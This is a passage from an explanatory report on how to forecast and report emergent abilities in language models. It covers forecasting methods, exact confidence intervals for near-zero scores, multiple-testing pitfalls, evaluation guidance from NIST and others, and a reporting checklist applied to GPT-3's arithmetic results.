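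The researchers tested the method on Delphi, an open family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the largest model's GSM8K score, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. The method extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in training operations, compared with fourfold for Snell and colleagues. The forecast's accuracy depended on repeating training runs with different random seeds. Across nine choices of which models to include, the average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most scales, but 10.2 points with only the seeds from the original release.

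Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline. For the Qwen2.5 family on a mathematics competition, the ordinary curve predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. A forecast of zero would have missed by only 12 points. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points, so its advantage over a forecast of zero is much smaller than its advantage over the ordinary curve. The method also requires worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities people most want to forecast.

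### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

The probability a model gives to the correct answer usually rises steadily with scale, but that probability alone isn't enough to predict the score on a multiple-choice question. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced this to the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change as models grow.

In this hypothetical three-option question, the probability of the right option doubles with each tenfold increase in model size. Its share is its probability divided by the combined probability of all three options. The last two rows show two possible outcomes for the largest model.

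| Parameters | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Right option's share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 25% | Wrong |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% | Wrong |
| 100 billion, A levels off | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 50% | Right |
| 100 billion, A keeps rising | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | Wrong |

A forecaster who correctly predicted 0.20 for the right option still would not know whether the model would answer correctly.

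Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.20 on each of two questions. If the strongest wrong option has 0.15 on both, the model gets both right. If it has 0.05 on one and 0.25 on the other, the average is the same, but the model gets one wrong. To forecast accuracy, a team would therefore have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which offers some hope of doing this. But for any given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could extrapolate them accurately.

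### Forecasts during training

A developer may also want to use early checkpoints to forecast how a model will score at the end of training. Patel and colleagues tried this with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They had 80 proxies of the kind described earlier for ranking models, which measure how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's solution. For each benchmark, they chose the proxy that best extrapolated from the first half of the early checkpoints to the second half, then fitted a curve relating that proxy to accuracy. They fitted the curve using checkpoints up to step 80,000 and compared its prediction with the score at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training.

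| Benchmark | Error using the proxy | Error using general loss | Error using computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 points | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy more than halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable to the baselines on the other five, which overstates its performance on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. All the results come from a single training run, no proxy worked best in every case, and the ten benchmarks are fairly easy multiple-choice tests. On six harder reasoning benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated only the proxies, not the models' accuracy, across an increase in computation of about four times.

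Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasts of when induction would appear in individual training runs. Induction is the copying of earlier patterns, which Olsson and colleagues traced to two attention heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and tracked the first head, which records the previous token. The head's score, like the progress measures for grokking, is an internal signal that changes before behaviour does. The program raised an alarm when the score reached 0.10.

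Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a rule can forecast an ability rather than just detect it as it appears.

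To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not develop the ability, either because the language contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. Howe fixed the rules for the three tests in new settings before training the models.

| Test | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, 15 seeds left out of the fit | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
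| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

In another language, the previous token was useful even without repetition, so the first head formed even when induction could not follow. As a result, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which the ability could never develop. An alarm that also required an early improvement in copying produced no false alarms in these runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. A precursor is therefore reliable only if nothing else would cause it to form, or if a second signal confirms it.

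The rule in the table was revised because Howe found that halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. The revised rule covers more settings but is less precise. It puts the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so for an alarm at step 5,000 the interval runs from 5,550 to 6,800. This is about four times as wide as the original rule's 300 steps. Five successes out of five are compatible with an interval that works only 55% of the time, and zero false alarms in 33 blocked runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

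### Why one large training run is different

These experiments show that some abilities of small models can be forecast from earlier measurements, sometimes with useful prediction intervals. But a leading laboratory training one very large model lacks much of what made these forecasts work.

Howe knew which head to watch because other researchers had already explained induction. For most abilities that worry safety teams, nobody knows the precursor. A laboratory also has only one full-scale run, so it can't measure how much the timing varies between seeds, and it has no matching runs in which the ability is blocked. Howe suggests building a collection of such runs, but smaller runs would show only how often the alarm fails at their scale. The alarm would also need recalibrating after any change to the training method that alters the timing.

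Forecasts across model sizes have a similar gap. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one Delphi model, its developers forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They predict the probabilities of correct answers from the amount of computation, then convert these to accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. That curve can be fitted only if some existing model already has the ability, so this method cannot forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

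### Forecasts made beforehand and fits made afterwards

If a proxy found after an ability appeared would have forecast it, the ability was arguably predictable, because the information was already in the smaller models even if nobody had noticed it. But a search through enough proxies will find one that seems to work. If each of 80 useless proxies had an independent 5% chance of an accurate forecast, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. Patel and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each proxy from early checkpoints alone, although they did not test how much the results depend on where the early period ends.

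One proxy in Howe's experiments on grokking failed in this way. An internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a preregistered follow-up it raised false alarms and turned out to detect mostly the experimenter's changes to training rather than the coming ability.

Withholding the larger models' results from the forecast is a partial safeguard, because the researchers usually know those results while they design the method. The evidence is strongest when researchers fix the forecasting rule before the results exist.

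| Forecast | Did the researchers fix it before the result existed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, four tasks | No, the larger models already existed | Within 0.1 in loss |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | Yes | Never checked |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | No, the largest model already existed | Within 3 points |
| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks | No, the final checkpoint already existed | Average error of 2.4 points |
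| marin-community, loss of the largest Delphi model | Yes | Within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation |
| Howe, three new settings | Yes, in a public repository the author controls | 24 of 25 events inside the interval |

The two forecasts that were made beforehand and then checked were of the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model and of one elementary ability in two-layer networks. Neither shows that anyone can forecast a complex ability in a large model before it appears.

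A team that finds a proxy only after the ability has appeared can report that the smaller models contained a signal of it. To claim that the signal forecasts the ability, the team should fix its forecasting rule and then test it on a model family or set of seeds that nobody has yet trained. A team that could not forecast the jump should likewise report only that particular methods failed with particular models, since a better method may still succeed with the same data.

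## Reporting an emergence claim

Readers of an emergence claim often see little more than a graph of scores against model size. The graph doesn't show how many questions each model answered, how many prompts the researchers tried, or whether they left out a model that didn't fit the curve. Readers also won't know about failed forecasts or missing controls unless the researchers report them.

### What the existing guidance covers

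No standards body seems to have written rules specifically for emergence claims. The closest alternatives are general proposals from researchers and official guidance on benchmark testing, most of which is still in draft.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that researchers should break scores down by features likely to affect performance, and release every recorded result along with the details of every test item. In their example, a program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but that average concealed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. With item-level answers to an addition test, a reader could score the sums that need carrying separately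 or try a different metric.

Miller (2024) of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the similar questions someone could have asked. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and comparing models question by question. Suppose two models score 40% and 45% on the same 1,000 questions. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.7 to 9.3 points. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, because both tend to miss the same questions, comparing them question by question narrows the interval to 1.9 to 8.1 points.

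Readers also need to know how much of the test was in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the leading models of 30 developers and found usable information about this overlap for nine. Four had open training data, and the other five developers had published overlap figures or filtered out test items beforehand. This standard was lenient, since the researchers did not judge the quality of each developer's method. To show what can happen without such figures, they cite GPT-4. OpenAI reported strong results on programming contest problems and said there was no contamination, but others then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried.

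On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider giving item-level results as well as totals, release transcripts and qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers wanted more guidance on reliability. A model that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same tasks or fail unpredictably on different ones, and a single run can't distinguish the two.

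The draft was still the version in use that July, when *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cited it. This network of nine countries and the European Union advises testers to define what they are measuring and to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. But its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is what most disputes about emergence concern.

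NIST has also published a report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, which its *New Report* introduced in February 2026. NIST's later drafts are less relevant here. One sets out a four-stage method for building custom tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Another, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI improves people's performance, known as uplift. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

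### A checklist for readers and researchers

The table combines the general proposals with checks from the research on emergence. The middle column lists some people who proposed a reporting rule and others whose experiments show why it matters.

| What to report | Basis | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of emergence | Wei and colleagues; Krakauer and colleagues | Whether the claim is about a sharp rise, unpredictability, lack of training or internal change |
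| Horizontal axis and its spacing | Du and colleagues | Whether the rise would look sharp on another axis |
| Every model tested, with version and date | Vaccaro; Ivanova | Whether the researchers dropped models that didn't fit |
| Main metric and a continuous companion | Schaeffer and colleagues | Whether the scoring rule created the jump |
| Items, number correct and interval at each size | Miller; NIST | Whether a score of zero could hide some ability |
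| Number of training runs (seeds) at each size | Zhao and colleagues | Whether one unusual run created the jump |
| Full prompts, settings and number of attempts | Vaccaro; International Network | Whether the largest model had a better prompt |
| Controls and their results | Mitchell; Ivanova | Whether a cheaper strategy or the answer format explains the scores |
| Human data | Mitchell; Ivanova | Whether the items are sound, and how any comparison with people was made |
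| Knowledge of the training data | Zhang and colleagues; Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Whether practice or leaked items explain the jump |
| Internal evidence | Krakauer and colleagues; Olsson and colleagues | Whether anything inside the model reorganised |
| Forecasts and when the team fixed them | Snell and colleagues; Howe | Whether the rise was predictable |
| Failed or dropped analyses, and the number of tasks searched | Vaccaro; Burnell and colleagues (2023) | Whether the jump is the best of many attempts |

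A team can enter "not done" on any line. This narrows what the team can claim, but readers then know that the check wasn't run, whereas a blank could also mean that the team ran the check and disliked the result.

The entry on prompts needs some care, because using the same prompts for every model and adapting them to each one are both defensible. The International Network recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but allows testers to adapt prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. A team that adapts prompts in an emergence study should spend the same effort on the smallest model as on the largest, and report how many versions it tried on each.

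### Why "absent" needs an upper bound

The standard definition of emergence requires that smaller models lack the ability, so the scores near zero carry much of the argument. They are also where the usual error bars fail. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller's standard error is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. When a model gets nothing right, s is 0 and so is the standard error, which would mean that the team knows the true accuracy perfectly.

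The formula relies on an approximation for large samples. An exact interval avoids it by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result. If a model's accuracy is a, its chance of getting all 100 questions wrong is (1 − a)^100. This chance falls to 2.5% when a is 3.6%, so 3.6% is the upper end of the 95% interval. (The earlier figure of about 3% is a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of error at the top and none at the bottom.)

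| Result | Interval from the usual formula | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3 to 6.3% | 0.6 to 8.5% |
| 0 of 2,000 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.2% |
| 25 of 100, with four options each | 16.5 to 33.5% | 16.9 to 34.7% |

A team whose model gets 0 out of 100 answers correct should report "accuracy below 3.6%", not "the ability is absent". A rise from 0 to 3 correct out of 100 is also weak evidence of progress. If two equally accurate models got three answers right between them, one model would have all three about a quarter of the time.

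These limits affect the earlier rule for a jump, which allows a rise of no more than 5 points before the steep part. Suppose three models get 0, 3 and 80 out of 100. The scores meet the rule, but the second model's true accuracy could be as high as 8.5%, so the true rise might be more than 5 points. If the second model instead got 60 out of 2,000, also 3%, the interval would run from about 2% to 4%, which would keep the rise under 5 points.

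A report that a model scored "at chance" on a multiple-choice test needs an upper bound on its accuracy too. A model that gets 25 out of 100 four-option questions right could have a true accuracy of nearly 35%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it could know about 13% of the answers.

### Items that succeed or fail together

All these intervals assume that the items are independent. Word problems built from one template are not independent, and neither are translations of the same problem. Miller examined a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of translations raised one model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

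For groups of equal size, Miller's correction amounts to

corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. For 100 sums from ten templates, m is 10. A correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the standard error. If the items in each template always succeed or fail together, the team has only ten independent results, and the upper limit for a score of zero rises from 3.6% to 31%. Researchers should report the number of groups as well as the number of items.

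The right interval also depends on how far the team wants to generalise. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A claim that a model can add is about sums in general, so it needs the wider interval.

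A team that tests each item several times but publishes only the average score hides how much results vary between attempts and between items. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, average scores on a set of table puzzles and a set of logic problems were both about 83%. But on the table puzzles, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same item, and more from item to item, than they did on the logic problems.

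### Jumps found by searching

Intervals for a single task are too optimistic if the team chose the task because its scores jumped. If noise alone gives each of 200 tasks a 1% chance of meeting the rule for a jump, the team should expect about two false jumps.

A study that tests many tasks for sudden jumps in ability can limit false positives by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, keeping the overall chance of a false jump to at most 5% requires a false-positive rate of 0.025% for each task. The 5% limit holds whether or not the tasks are independent, but this method may miss real jumps unless the tests are large.

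Retesting a candidate is usually more informative. New questions can rule out a lucky selection of items, but ruling out an unusual training run requires new seeds or another model family. Either way, the team should report that it found one jump among 200 tasks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) give the same warning about breaking scores into small groups, and recommend choosing the groups in advance where possible.

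### The GPT-3 arithmetic claim

The table applies the checklist to GPT-3's score on three-digit addition.

| Entry | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of emergence | Added later | Wei and colleagues applied their definition in 2022 |
| Axis | Reported | Parameters, with the same number of training tokens for every model |
| Models | Reported | Eight sizes, with none between 13 and 175 billion parameters |
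| Main metric | Reported | Exact match |
| Continuous companion | Partly added later | Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, but not three-digit addition |
| Items and uncertainty | Items reported | 2,000 random sums, which imply intervals of about 7 to 9% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 78 to 82% for the largest |
| Seeds | Unknown | One model at each size, so nobody knows how much another run would differ |
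| Prompts | Reported in part | The number of worked examples is known, but not how many wordings the developers tried |
| Controls | Partly reported | The developers searched the training text for the sums, but the effect of the answer format on small models is unknown |
| Human data | Unknown | This matters only if someone compares GPT-3 with people |
| Training data | Partly reported | 17 of the 2,000 sums turned up in the training text |
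| Internal evidence | Unknown | Outsiders do not have the model's parameters |
| Forecasts | Unknown | The loss was predictable, but there is no known advance forecast of this score |
| Dropped analyses | Unknown | There is no public plan to compare with the published results |

Exact copies of the sums can't explain the result. If GPT-3 had memorised all 17, leaving them out would lower its score only from 80% to 79.8%. Reworded copies are harder to exclude, because string searches miss them. A search for a sum written on one line would probably miss the same sum set out in a column. Zhang and colleagues point out that such searches also flag harmless matches, such as stock phrases.

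The evidence for a large difference between the two biggest models is very good, since their intervals are far apart, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker. A fair statement would be, "With worked examples in the prompt, exact-match accuracy on three-digit addition was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, with one training run at each size and no models in between."

### Matching the words to the evidence

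Each of these statements needs different support.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Scores rose sharply on this metric" | Scores and intervals for every model, with the same prompt and an explicit rule for "sharply" |
| "The choice of metric does not explain the rise" | A sharp rise on a suitable continuous metric too, with a check that the models are not just learning the answer format |
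| "Greater scale caused the rise in this model family" | The same training data, prompts and practice at every size, and either several runs per size or a consistent pattern across neighbouring sizes |
| "The smaller models showed no sign of the ability" | Upper bounds close to zero, or to chance, in an easier format as well as the original one |
| "These methods failed to forecast the rise" | Forecasts that the team fixed without seeing the larger models' results, and a baseline for comparison |
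| "A new mechanism formed" | A mechanism that is missing from models without the ability and present in those with it, and interventions showing that the ability depends on it |

Each statement needs its own evidence. A mechanism can grow steadily while accuracy jumps, so a team may be able to support the last statement without the second. Evidence for the first statement does not establish any of the others, however large the jump.

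Almost no study can support the common claims that an ability is "unpredictable" or "requires 100 billion parameters", because forecasting methods that nobody has tried might predict it, and untried training data or model designs might produce it in a smaller model.

### Cost and secrecy

Many teams may lack the resources to do all this. Burnell and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that labelling items takes a lot of work and that detailed results need more space than conferences allow. They suggest putting those results in supplementary files and weighing the resources required against the harm a failure could do. Much of the checklist takes little work because it consists of facts the team already has. Seven models answering 2,000 sums produce only 14,000 answers, which fit in a small file. Extra training runs and analysis of a model's internals take more time and computing power, and a team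 without the resources for them can make a narrower claim.

If a team publishes every test item, later models may train on them. If the items are hard to replace, the team could release some and keep the rest private, though readers would have to trust whoever holds the private part. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing private tests with a trusted third party. The team could also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter test items out of their training data. This works only if the copy includes the string and developers filter for it.

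Laboratories also have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, but they can disclose more than they usually do. Five of the developers in Zhang and colleagues' study had reported on the overlap between their training and test data without releasing the training data, and others supplied new information when the researchers asked. A laboratory that won't reveal how much computation it used could still state each model's computation as a multiple of the smallest model's, which is enough to draw the curve on a logarithmic axis.

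Giving developers a reason to measure overlap is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to calculate it using shared tools and benchmarks. A few were interested, but most had no incentive to take part. Government testing may help with leaked items. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on hidden data, starting with image analysis. But testing on hidden items can't show whether a developer trained its model on similar tasks. A laboratory may have good reasons to keep that information secret, but readers should then treat the cause of a jump in performance as unknown.

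### A minimum version for outside testers

People who can only send prompts to a finished model can still produce a useful report if it includes:

- the exact name and version of every model they tested, the dates of the tests, and anything the developer has disclosed about size
- the full prompt and settings, the number of attempts, and the number of other prompts they tried
- the number of new items, how many are variants of one another, and the number each model got right, with exact intervals
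- every answer, scored by the main metric and by one that gives partial credit
- at least one control for a cheaper strategy, and results from people if the report compares models with them
- a list of what they could not find out, which will usually include the training data, the seeds and the internal mechanism

If a language model grades the answers, Ivanova advises choosing a different kind of model from the one under test, because a similar model may struggle with the same items. The testers should also have people grade a sample of the answers and report how often the human and model grades agree.

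A result in this form might read: "In November 2026, we gave two models the same 2,000 new sums and the same prompt. Model A got 40 right (2%, interval 1.4 to 2.7%) and model B got 1,540 right (77%, interval 75 to 79%). The developer does not disclose the size or training data of either." This is strong evidence that model B is better at these sums, but it can't show that scale is the reason.
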